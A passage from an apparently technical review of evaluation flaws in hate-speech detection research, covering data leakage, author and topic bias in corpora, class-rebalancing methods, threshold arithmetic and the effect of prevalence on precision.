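A third team, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Nunes (2019), reported a different leak in the public code in *Stop PropagHate at SemEval-2019 Tasks 5 and 6*. Ten-fold cross-validation requires a new model for each round, but the LSTM code kept training the same one. From the second round on, the model had already trained on the tweets it was tested on. Its macro F1 was 0.76 in the first round, the only one without the leak, and rose to 0.92 by the ninth. When the team rebuilt the system and fixed this, with racism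 and sexism merged into one class, it scored 0.72 in cross-validation and 0.78 on 1,691 tweets that they had set aside.

Badjatiya and colleagues replied that the public code was not their final version. It also lacked the decision-tree stage, so readers cannot tell from it how they arrived at 0.93. Arango and colleagues have stronger support for their explanation, because they got a macro F1 of 0.931 when they trained the embeddings on all the tweets.

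### The corrected scores

Arango and colleagues then fixed the one fault in each system and left the settings as they were. For the oversampling system, they split the data first and copied only the hateful tweets in the training set. For the embedding system, they trained the LSTM on the training tweets only. These are the F1 scores:

| Class or average | Embedding system, replicated | Embedding system, corrected | Oversampling system, replicated | Oversampling system, corrected |
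|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
| Racist | 0.940 | 0.702 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sexist | 0.893 | 0.609 | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| Weighted average | 0.946 | 0.807 | 0.944 | 0.843 |
| Macro average | 0.931 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.796 |

(The paper calls the weighted average "micro", but its precision and recall differ, so it cannot be one.)

Both macro scores drop below 0.80, and the corrected embedding system finds fewer than half of the sexist tweets. It also loses its lead over simpler methods. In the published results, it was 18 points ahead of a logistic regression on short character sequences, like Waseem and Hovy's. When Mishra and colleagues compared their version of the system with a regression of this kind, the regression scored slightly higher, with a weighted F1 of 0.838 against 0.824.

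The two faults inflated macro F1 by 20 and 15 points, but the weighted average by only 14 and 10. Both systems label most harmless tweets correctly with or without a leak, so the leak mainly raises the scores on the rare classes, which count for two thirds of the macro average. Balanced accuracy, kappa and the MCC would have risen too, because they use the same confusion matrix. These metrics correct for class imbalance but not for memorised answers, so anyone checking a high score also has to check how the researchers split the training and test data.

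One warning sign in the replicated scores is that the oversampling system did better on racist and sexist tweets than on harmless ones, even though harmless tweets are far more common in the corpus.

### Two accounts and 65% of the hate

The corrected scores still come from tests on the same corpus. To see how the two systems handled other tweets, Arango and colleagues trained them on all of Waseem and Hovy's corpus and tested them on 9,000 tweets from HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hatred of immigrants and women. About 42% of these tweets are hateful. The systems' macro F1 scores were 0.475 and 0.472, and each found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Their accuracies were 60.8% and 59.7%, compared with 58.0% for labeling every tweet not hateful.

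Agrawal and Awekar had seen similar results in their own tests, where their network trained on tweets had an F1 of 0.07 on Formspring posts and 0.10 on Wikipedia comments. They attributed this to differences in bullying between platforms, but that cannot be the whole reason, because HatEval's tweets come from the same platform as the training data. The problem also affects other systems. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, cite a study in which BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro F1 when moved from one abusive-language dataset to another.

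Arango and colleagues looked for the cause in who wrote the corpus. By late 2018 they could recover 14,949 of its tweets, from 1,590 users. Eight users wrote all the racist tweets, 491 wrote all the sexist ones, and two wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. Arango and colleagues considered a hypothetical rule that labels every tweet by one of these two users racist, every tweet by the other sexist, and everything else harmless. They reported an F1 of 0.87 for the rule, for both the micro and the macro average. From the shares they give for the two users (96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones), the mean of the three classes' F1 scores is 0.84. The 0.87 is the F1 of the averaged precision and recall, a formula that gives a higher score. Even 0.84 is higher than either corrected system's macro F1.

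The two systems had no access to user names, but they could learn an author's favourite subjects and phrases. Mishra and colleagues showed that information about authors alone can predict some of the labels in this corpus. They ignored the text and described each author only by who followed whom on Twitter. Decision trees using this information reached an F1 of 0.71 on sexist tweets, against 0.72 for a logistic regression trained on the text. Combining the two raised the F1 to 0.82. On racist tweets, the follower network gave an F1 of only 0.01, partly because the five racist authors in their copy of the corpus were isolated in the network or also wrote sexist tweets.

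In another experiment, Arango and colleagues split the corpus three times so that no author appeared in both the training and the test set. Averaged over the three splits, macro F1 fell to 0.439 for the embedding system and 0.349 for the oversampling system, which found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

Arango and colleagues conclude that the systems had been learning to recognise users. That is plausible, but the splits also changed the kind and proportion of hateful tweets. The most prolific racist author was always in the training set, so the hateful tweets in the test sets were almost all sexist. Between 27% and 32% of the training tweets were hateful, compared with 33%, 59% and 66% of the test tweets. These differences would also have lowered the scores of a classifier that had learned nothing about individual authors.

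### A limit of 250 tweets per user

To repair the corpus, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class. That left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. They then added the 1,430 hateful tweets of Davidson and colleagues, with the same limit, and trained both systems again. "New authors" in this table means a test on tweets by users who are not in the training set:

| Training data | Test data | Embedding system: F1 on hate | Embedding system: macro F1 | Embedding system: balanced accuracy | Oversampling system: F1 on hate | Oversampling system: macro F1 | Oversampling system: balanced accuracy |
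|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | New authors | 0.235 | 0.439 | 0.544 | 0.067 | 0.349 | 0.508 |
| Repaired corpus | New authors | 0.693 | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.767 |
| Original corpus | HatEval | 0.211 | 0.475 | 0.542 | 0.216 | 0.472 | 0.533 |
| Repaired corpus | HatEval | 0.528 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.623 | 0.541 | 0.599 |

On HatEval, F1 on hate rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for the embedding system and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the oversampling system, with about half as many training tweets. Arango and colleagues treat this as evidence that the spread of authors matters, but much of the gain comes from flagging more tweets. Calling every HatEval tweet hateful gives an F1 of 0.59, higher than the embedding system's score, and the oversampling system flagged about three quarters of the tweets. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, fell slightly for the embedding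 system and rose by less than seven points for the oversampling system.

The repair limited how many tweets came from the prolific authors, added hateful tweets from a second corpus, and raised the share of hateful tweets from 32% to 42%, the same as in HatEval. Any of these changes could have made the systems flag more tweets as hateful. The good scores on new authors may also be misleading. About half of the hateful tweets in the repaired corpus, and none of the harmless ones, came from Davidson and colleagues' keyword search, so a classifier could do well partly by telling the two corpora apart.

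Other researchers often cannot check for prolific authors, because many datasets contain only texts and labels. Davidson and colleagues gave Arango and colleagues the information they needed. The HatEval organisers declined, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language, not users. Arango and colleagues accept the need for privacy but want dataset creators to disclose at least whether a few people wrote a large share of the messages.

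### Football as a sign of hate

Search terms can give a classifier a shortcut too. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, merged all kinds of abuse into one class in six datasets, and ran the same simple classifier, FastText, on each. They also counted how many of the abusive posts contained at least one word from a list of abusive words:

| Dataset | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts with a listed word | How the creators found posts | Macro F1 |
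|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments from the Kaggle contest | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% | Random, then boosted | 0.882 |
| Founta and colleagues' tweets | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% | Random, then boosted | 0.873 |
| Messages from Usenet and elsewhere | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% | Random, then boosted | 0.833 |
| Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% | By search term | 0.805 |
| Comments from Yahoo and elsewhere | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% | By topic | 0.718 |
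| Facebook comments | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% | By topic | 0.704 |

These scores rise with the share of abuse that uses openly abusive words, which a classifier can learn easily. Waseem and Hovy's corpus is the exception, with few such words and an F1 of 0.805. Class imbalance does not explain the scores, since the dataset with the least abuse has the highest macro F1, and two datasets with about 14% abuse are more than 15 points apart.

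Wiegand and colleagues traced the exception to the subject of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus, many of which discuss whether women are fit to be football commentators. The four words most closely associated with abuse in that corpus are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", whereas in the tweets of Founta and colleagues they are swear words and insults.

Wiegand and colleagues tested the effect on a classifier by training one on the corpus and giving it 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. Removing 25 topic words from the corpus, 0.2% of its vocabulary, lowered the macro F1 from 0.805 to 0.747. Removing Waseem and Hovy's 17 search words instead lowered it to 0.763. The full effect is probably larger, since they looked for topic words only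 among the 100 words most closely associated with abuse.

They saw the same pattern in other datasets gathered by topic. In the comments from Yahoo and elsewhere, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, and "Hollywood" is one of the words most predictive of abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In the Facebook comments, common Arabic first names are strongly associated with abuse.

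Testing on a different dataset exposes these shortcuts, because they rarely carry over. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had macro F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other five datasets. Classifiers trained on the Kaggle comments and tested on Founta and colleagues' tweets, or the reverse, scored less than four points below classifiers trained on the test dataset itself. Researchers disagree about why some datasets transfer better than others. Yin and Zubiaga report that Swamy and colleagues attribute better transfer to a larger share of abusive posts, but the two datasets that transferred best for Wiegand and colleagues had the least abuse of the six.

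Some kinds of abuse have only one dataset, so researchers cannot run such a test. In those cases, Wiegand and colleagues suggest listing the words most closely associated with each label and adding random posts that contain any that look suspicious. Random tweets about football, for example, are seldom sexist. Adding them would reduce topic bias by weakening the link between football and the sexism label, but it would also increase the class imbalance by making sexist tweets a smaller share of the corpus.

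## 2019 to 2026: what happens when abusive-language corpora are rebalanced

Adding random football tweets to a corpus weakens the false association between football and abuse, but it also makes abuse rarer. Most researchers concerned about class imbalance instead make the classes more even. They can rebalance the training set alone or the whole corpus before splitting off a test set, but only the first method allows a fair comparison.

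If researchers rebalance only the training set, the test set keeps its original share of abuse, so a change in the score reflects a change in the classifier. Rebalancing the whole corpus also makes the test set easier, as happened when Agrawal and Awekar copied posts before the split. If the share of hateful test posts went from 7% to half, the F1 on hate for classifier B from the opening example would rise from 0.56 to 0.80 with no change to the classifier, and anyone who had just balanced the corpus could mistake the higher score for an improvement.

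### Six treatments

Here is what the common treatments do to a training set of 70 hateful and 930 harmless posts:

| Treatment | What it changes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Copies minority examples | Adds 860 copies of hateful posts |
| SMOTE | Invents minority examples | Adds 860 synthetic hateful posts |
| Undersampling | Deletes majority examples | Deletes 860 harmless posts and keeps 70 |
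| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on minority examples | Counts each hateful post 13.3 times |
| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on easy examples | Depends on the classifier's probabilities |
| Threshold-moving | Lowers the probability needed for a flag | Flags posts above 0.07 instead of 0.5 |

Oversampling and class weights are nearly equivalent because including a post 13 times adds the same amount to the total loss as multiplying its loss by 13. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) works on texts represented as lists of numbers. It picks a minority example and one of its nearest neighbours from the same class, then creates a new example at a point between them. That point may not correspond to any actual post.

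Focal loss ignores class sizes. If p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, the loss on a text is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Focal loss with γ = 0 is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, a text keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy loss if the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 81% if that probability is 0.1. Most harmless posts are easy to classify, so their combined weight drops and the harder minority examples count for more.

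### Why balanced training acts like a lower threshold

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is hateful are the product of two factors:

(hateful posts / harmless posts) × (probability of the text among hateful posts / probability of the text among harmless posts)

Balancing the training set changes only the prior odds that a post is hateful, from 70/930 to 1. A classifier that learns the balanced set's true probabilities will multiply its odds by 930/70, or 13.3, for every post. A word ten times as common in hateful posts as in others now gives odds of 10 to 1 instead of 0.75 to 1, so the classifier labels the post hateful.

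Milder rebalancing works in the same way. Going from an imbalance ratio of r to a smaller ratio s multiplies the odds by r/s, so halving the ratio doubles them:

| Probability of hate before | After balancing to 1:1 | After halving the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

When hate makes up 7% of the training set, a threshold of 0.5 after full balancing flags the same posts as a threshold of 0.07 before it. Threshold-moving achieves the same result without retraining. In *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024) tested a version that divides the classifier's probability for each class by that class's share of the training set and picks the class with the largest result. If p is the probability of hate, hate wins when p/0.07 exceeds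 (1 − p)/0.93, that is, when p exceeds 0.07.

A threshold of 0.07 counts a miss as 13.3 times as bad as a false alarm, as balanced accuracy does. Full balancing therefore pushes a classifier towards high balanced accuracy and away from high plain accuracy. Macro F1 penalizes false alarms on the rare class more heavily than balanced accuracy does, and its best threshold usually lies between 0.07 and 0.5. None of this improves the classifier's ranking of posts from least to most hateful.

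Real classifiers depart from the formula because a network may memorise the copies made by oversampling, undersampling discards information, and SMOTE changes what the minority class looks like. Readers can therefore ask of each experiment whether the treatment did more than move the decision threshold and whether it did any damage.

### English tweets gain and German tweets lose

Steimel, Dakota and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual Abusive Language Detection*, resampled English and German training data but left the test sets unchanged. They used 15,715 English tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset, with racism and sexism merged into one abusive class, and 5,009 German tweets from GermEval 2018, a competition on offensive language. Roughly a third of the tweets in each set are abusive.

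Steimel and colleagues first compared types of classifier without any resampling. Every neural network they tried gave every tweet the majority label in both languages, for a macro F1 of 40.6 in English and 39.7 in German. Class imbalance is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the ratio is only about 2 to 1 and other teams' networks had learned a good deal from the same English corpus. They describe their search for good settings as non-exhaustive.

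They then resampled the data for a support vector machine. Besides SMOTE and three variants of it, they tried two undersampling methods that choose which tweets to delete. One of these, edited nearest neighbours, removes tweets that look untypical of their surroundings. The counts and accuracies below follow from the published precision and recall:

| Language and treatment | Abusive tweets found | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
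|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none | 218 of 496 | 37 | 80.0% | 72.5 |
| English, SMOTE | 378 of 496 | 220 | 78.5% | 76.3 |
| English, edited nearest neighbours | 287 of 496 | 64 | 82.6% | 77.9 |
| German, none | 97 of 171 | 40 | 77.2% | 73.3 |
| German, SMOTE | 89 of 171 | 64 | 70.8% | 66.7 |
| German, edited nearest neighbours | 121 of 171 | 92 | 71.6% | 70.0 |

On the English data, SMOTE did roughly what the odds formula predicts. Recall on abuse rose from 44% to 76%, a 73% increase, with 160 more hits and 183 more false alarms. Accuracy fell because fewer than half of the extra flags were right, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the classifier that found more abuse. Its accuracy was still well above the majority-class baseline of 68.4%.

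In German, all six rebalancing methods lowered macro F1. With SMOTE, the classifier caught fewer abusive tweets than it did without rebalancing and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for labeling a tweet abusive can never reduce the number of abusive tweets caught, so the synthetic tweets must have made the classifier worse.

Steimel and colleagues concluded that methods do not carry over from one language to another, but their choice of features may also explain the different results. The German classifier used 69,541 features, the number that had given the best score without resampling on the same 500 test tweets, so resampling was compared with a baseline already tuned to that test set. The English classifier used 70,000 features, far from its best setting. Resampling improved on this weak baseline, but choosing better features or a different classifier helped more.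 With 24,350 features and no resampling, the English classifier had scored 78.4, higher than any resampled version. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 80.5 on the English tweets without resampling.

### Eight datasets and a gain of 0.6 points

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on abusive language. They fine-tuned BERT on eight English datasets with imbalance ratios from 6.5 to 20.3, five with two classes and three with more. They tested eight established methods for handling imbalance and two of their own, tuned each on validation data, and trained every model three times from different random starting points.

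One of their own treatments copies abusive posts but swaps some of the abusive words for similar ones from a list of 3,331 terms. The other adds abusive posts from other datasets. It suited only six of the eight datasets, helped on three, and has no overall average. For the rest, the averages over all eight datasets are these:

| Treatment | Average macro F1 | Datasets where it beat no treatment |
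|---|---|---|
| None | 74.02 | – |
| Oversampling | 74.64 | 7 |
| Focal loss | 74.51 | 7 |
| Copies with swapped abusive words | 74.23 | 6 |
| Undersampling | 74.20 | 3 |
| Class weights | 74.12 | 5 |
| Focal loss with class weights | 74.01 | 5 |
| Copies with words replaced by a language model | 73.92 | 4 |
| Threshold-moving | 73.82 | 3 |
| Over- and undersampling combined | 73.65 | 3 |

The best treatment gains 0.6 points on average. Many of the gains on individual datasets are smaller than the spread between training runs, and one of focal loss's seven wins is by 0.04 points. Even choosing the best method for each dataset by its test score would give an average of only 75.2. Zhang and colleagues write that the methods "did not significantly boost model performance".

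On the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, rebalancing raised F1 only a little for hate, the class that matters. Untreated BERT had an F1 of 40.5 on hate, about the same as the logistic regression that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber had trained in 2019. Oversampling raised it to 43.6 and the swapped-word copies to 44.1. With oversampling, F1 on the much larger offensive class fell from 94.5 to 94.0, so an average weighted by class size would have fallen from 90.5 to 90.3, even though macro F1 rose by 0.9.

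Threshold-moving is the most direct test of full balancing because it changes only the cut-off. It raised macro F1 on the three datasets with imbalance ratios below 8 and lowered it on the five with ratios above 11. The differences are small, but the pattern is consistent with the arithmetic. The cut-off drops to 0.13 at a ratio of 6.5 and to 0.07 at 13.3, where false positives can far outnumber the few true positives.

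### The rule of halving the ratio

Zhang and colleagues also searched for the best target ratio for over- and undersampling on each dataset. The best ratios in the 16 searches lay between 2 and 15, never at perfect balance. They recommend starting from half the original ratio, and suggest going a little higher for datasets of 10,000 texts or more and a little lower for smaller ones.

By the odds formula, halving the ratio doubles the predicted odds of the rare class, which is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to one third, whether the original ratio was 6 or 20. The rule is therefore a modest shift towards the rare class compared with full balancing, which at 7% prevalence would lower the threshold to 0.07.

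Zhang and colleagues derived this rough guide from the same eight datasets and did not test it on any others. On 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election, with an original ratio of 7.5, the best target ratio was 2.0 for oversampling and 6.1 for undersampling. If both methods only shifted the odds, the two targets would be the same.

The effect of class weights was even further from what the formula predicts. In one of the datasets, 7% of tweets are hateful, as in the opening example. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on hate from 0.1, which favours harmless tweets by 9 to 1, to 0.93, which favours hateful ones by 13 to 1. In theory, that lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.07, but F1 on hate in the validation data only rose from 75.5 to 76.6. Only a weight of 0.99 made a large difference, and it lowered F1 to 68.4. This may be because a large network fits nearly all its training examples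 whatever their weights, which leaves little loss for the weights to act on.

Focal loss also worked best when it down-weighted easy texts mildly. The best γ was usually 0.2, which reduces the loss on a text with p = 0.9 to 63% of its unweighted value.

### A less skewed sample of Civil Comments

Almost every treatment failed on one dataset, 5,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments platform, of which 8% were toxic. Zhang and colleagues suspected its size or its skew. They drew another 5,000 comments with a ratio of 7.5 instead of 11.5, and two larger samples with the original ratio. These are the macro F1 scores:

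| Comments | Toxic | No treatment | Oversampling | Undersampling | Focal loss | Threshold-moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.0% | 76.0 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| 5,000 | 11.8% | 79.0 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 79.5 |
| 20,000 | 8.0% | 79.2 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| 40,000 | 8.0% | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 77.7 |

Zhang and colleagues say the second row shows a substantial improvement from a smaller imbalance ratio. But they drew a new sample for that row, and they do not say that they kept the old test comments. They generally split each dataset at random, with 20% for testing. If they did so here, the share of toxic comments in the test set also rose from 8% to 11.8%.

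The rise in the test set's toxic share from 8% to 11.8% could by itself account for 1.8 of the 3.0 points that the untreated classifier gained in macro F1. If that classifier makes as many false alarms as misses, a macro F1 of 0.760 at 8% toxic means that it finds 56% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 3.8% of the others. At 11.8% toxic, the same two rates give a macro F1 of 0.778. The remaining 1.2 points are well within the spread between runs on that sample, which had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

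Larger samples are the better-supported remedy. The untreated classifier gained 3.2 points when the sample grew from 5,000 to 20,000 comments at the same class ratio. With 40,000 comments, only oversampling did better than no treatment, by 0.4 points.

### Ratios from 7:1 to 1:1

A study of hate speech detection across languages by Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) includes experiments within single languages. The English training set, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, had about seven harmless sentences for each hateful one, and the German set, from GermEval, had about four. The researchers copied or deleted training examples to reach ratios of 7:1, 2:1 and 1:1, but kept the test sets skewed. They trained two smaller neural networks and mBERT, a version of BERT that covers 104 languages.

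The German results for mBERT are the most orderly:

| Harmless to hateful in training | Precision on hate | Recall on hate | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1, harmless tweets copied | 67.6 | 50.9 | 75.0% | 70.1 |
| 2:1, harmless tweets deleted | 60.3 | 64.9 | 73.5% | 71.0 |
| 1:1, harmless tweets deleted | 56.8 | 70.5 | 71.7% | 70.0 |
| 1:1, hateful tweets copied | 61.0 | 66.6 | 74.2% | 71.8 |

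As the training set gets more even, the network trades precision for recall, and macro F1 moves by less than two points.

The English gain looks much larger. Balancing by copying raised mBERT's macro F1 from 72.6 to 98.7, and the model found every hateful sentence in the test set. No other result in the study comes close, and the published numbers do not fit the test set that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe, which has 63 hateful and 427 harmless sentences. The recalls for mBERT match a test set with 121 hateful and 450 harmless sentences. In German they match 1,202 positive tweets, the number with any kind of offensive label, rather than the 773 that counted as hate. So mBERT was apparently tested on different data from the other two networks. A leak between training and test data would also produce perfect recall after copying, as it did in the oversampling system of 2017 and 2018, but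 nothing in the study's description of its method confirms one.

The smaller networks gave erratic results. One found only 31% of the hateful English sentences at 7:1 while flagging 34% of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing. Another, trained on German data with seven harmless tweets for each hateful one, flagged 92% of the harmless test tweets, although such a skew should make a network flag fewer tweets. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the size of the dataset and that oversampling may suit larger ones, but results this unstable are weak evidence for that.

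### More balance, more false alarms

Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, worked with far more data. They trained several models on about 722,000 Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic, and again on a balanced set of 200,000. The balanced set had equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without mentions of identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". It also included paraphrases that a neural network had generated from templates. The test set stayed the same throughout:

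| Model | Area under the ROC curve, original → balanced | F1, original → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.76 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Three-layer neural network | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.72 |
| LSTM | 0.75 → 0.81 | 0.78 → 0.63 |

The area under the ROC curve rose and F1 fell for every model. A shift in the odds should not change the area, because it does not change how the comments are ranked. But Reichert and colleagues describe the first three models' output as yes or no, and an area computed from yes-or-no answers equals balanced accuracy, which full balancing favours. The F1 must be an average over both classes, since models barely better than chance on this data still scored about 0.5.

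After rebalancing, the LSTM's false positive rate rose from 4% to 24% on comments that mention an identity and from 2% to 20% on the others. Reichert and colleagues had hoped to reduce unfair flagging of comments about minorities. The ratio between the two rates did shrink, from 2 to 1.2, but the gap between them grew from two percentage points to four. Balancing is not the only possible cause, because the new training set was also smaller and partly artificial.

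Changing class proportions does not reliably fix unfair flagging. Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, tested three kinds of model on datasets with varying class distributions, and the models consistently did badly on tweets in African American Vernacular English.

### A corpus that was nearly balanced from the start

Some researchers build balance into a corpus when they collect it. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *ETHOS*, gathered 998 comments from YouTube and Reddit, 433 of them hateful. They chose which comments to label partly by selecting those that a preliminary classifier could not classify confidently, and they monitored the class shares as they went.

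To test whether balancing helped, they trained one support vector machine on a random three quarters of the comments and another on a balanced selection of the same size. They did this ten times, testing each time on a held-out eighth, or about 125 comments. Accuracy was 68.0% with balanced training and 63.2% with random training. This gain is large for such a small change in the training data. A random selection is already about 43% hateful, so moving to 50% multiplies the odds of the hateful class by only 1.3 and shifts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.43. With test sets this small, part of the difference may be due to chance.

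Mollas and colleagues also tried both classifiers on the tweets of Davidson and colleagues, counting only hate speech as positive:

| Training set | Accuracy | F1 on non-hate | F1 on hate | Mean of the two F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6% | 66.5 | 5.8 | 36.2 |
| Balanced | 43.6% | 54.5 | 19.9 | 37.2 |

Mollas and colleagues label the last column "weighted", but its numbers are plain means. They take the higher F1 on hate as support for balanced data. That score beats the F1 of 10.9 that comes from flagging every tweet, but both classifiers' accuracy is more than 40 points below the majority-class baseline of 94.2%, and the balanced one's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs. Neither classifier transferred well enough to say much about the effect of balance.

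### Can language models write the missing examples?

Researchers can now ask a language model to write new examples of rare classes instead of copying existing ones. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, August 2026) compared the two approaches on seven datasets of news topics, questions, emotions and similar labels, none of them about abuse. Each training set had 5,000 texts, and each method added about 5,000 more. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the test sets kept their original class shares.

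One of the simplest methods only inserts random punctuation into existing texts. Another, called EmbSMOTE, finds a point between two examples of a class, as SMOTE does, and then adds the real training text closest to that point. Its additions are therefore copies. The seven methods that use a language model range from plain paraphrasing to elaborate schemes that aim at gaps in the data. Macro F1 on five of the datasets was:

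| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Nothing added | Random punctuation | EmbSMOTE | Best language-model method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 1.1 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Emo, 6 emotions | 9.5 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.836 |
| TREC, 6 question types | 15.9 | 0.903 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| GoEmotions, 13 classes | 15.6 | 0.460 | 0.596 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| GoEmotions, 28 classes | 528 | 0.182 | 0.284 | 0.292 | 0.257 |

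Adding texts made no difference on the balanced dataset but helped a great deal on the skewed ones, where copies or near-copies did at least as well as newly written texts, except on TREC. Inoshita argues that new examples help when they stay typical of their class, and that varied wording matters little. Methods that spread their additions more evenly over the classes tended to do worse, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that full balance is rarely best.

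These gains are much larger than those on abusive language. Training time may explain part of the difference. Every classifier went through its data three times, so those with twice as many texts also had twice as many updates, and the untreated classifier may have stopped training too early. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten rounds. Having many small classes probably matters too, since an untreated model may never predict some of them, and each class counts equally in macro F1.

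Extra copies did not help the rarest classes. The smallest of the 28 emotion classes had as few as three training texts, and six classes, including grief and relief, had an F1 of 0 under all four methods that did not use a large language model. Two of the language-model methods occasionally identified some of these classes, with F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.33. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and, in one check, Qwen3-8B. Both are small by the standards of late 2026, so stronger models might write more useful examples.

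### When the test set is balanced too

The remaining comparison rebalances the whole corpus. Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi (2025), in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection*, evaluated 38 models on several versions of a large collection that others had merged from 18 sources. They tested each version by cross-validation on itself, so the class shares of the test data changed along with those of the training data. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored as follows:

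| Version | Texts | Hateful | Majority-class baseline | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned, unbalanced | 451,709 | 17.8% | 82.2% | 90.72% | 90.54 |
| Cleaned, balanced by deletion | 160,500 | 50% | 50% | 86.46% | 86.45 |
| Raw, balanced | 267,388 | 50% | 50% | 91.89% | 91.89 |

Abusaqer and colleagues conclude that balanced, moderately sized datasets of raw text are the best basis for a detector. In the first two rows, which use the same cleaned texts, accuracy fell by four points after balancing, but the baseline fell by 32, so the two accuracies are not comparable.

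The published averages allow a fairer comparison. On the unbalanced version, recall equals accuracy, so the averages must be weighted by class size. Precision, recall and F1 then imply that RoBERTa found about 69% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 82%. On the balanced version, balanced accuracy equals accuracy, which is 86%. The balanced model is better by that measure, although its accuracy is lower.

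If the balanced model were tested on the original mix, in which 17.8% of texts are hateful, and still misclassified about 13.5% of each class, its precision on hate would drop from 0.86 to 0.58 and its F1 on hate from 0.86 to 0.69. The F1 on hate of the model trained on unbalanced data works out to about 0.73. The balanced model would therefore find more hate but raise more false alarms, and its F1 would be slightly lower. The reported F1 of 86.45 applies to the rebalanced collection, in which half the texts are hateful, not to the original one.

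Scores were five points higher on the raw version than on the cleaned, balanced one. Abusaqer and colleagues attribute the gap to cleaning, which they think removes signals that models like RoBERTa can use. But cleaning also removed duplicate texts. If the raw version still contains duplicates, some of the gap may come from test texts that were also in the training data.

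## 2021 to 2026: testing on posts at the rate abuse really occurs

Half the texts in a balanced test set are hateful, but on a large social media platform the share is usually below 1%. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier estimates from 0.003% to 0.7%, depending on the platform and the period.

A classifier's precision at such rates depends on its recall, its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless posts that it flags) and the prevalence. As a share of all posts, its correct flags equal prevalence × recall, and its false alarms equal (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

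precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Classifier B from the opening example finds 71.4% of hateful posts and flags 6.5% of harmless ones. If it keeps both rates on test sets of 1,000 posts with different shares of hate, it scores as follows:

| Hateful posts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision on hate | F1 on hate | Accuracy | Majority-class baseline |
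|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 357 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 82% | 50% |
| 7% | 50 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 92% | 93% |
| 0.7% | 5 | 64 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 93% | 99.3% |

As hateful posts become rarer in the test set, classifier B's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.13 and its accuracy rises from 82% to 93%, even though its error rates on hateful and non-hateful posts stay the same. A skewed test set therefore inflates accuracy, and a balanced or enriched one precision and F1.

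The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that a post is hateful, multiplied by recall and divided by the false-alarm rate. For B, recall divided by the false-alarm rate is 11. At 0.7% prevalence there are 142 harmless posts for each hateful one, so about 13 of B's flags are wrong for each correct one. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, B would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 6.5% to 0.5%.

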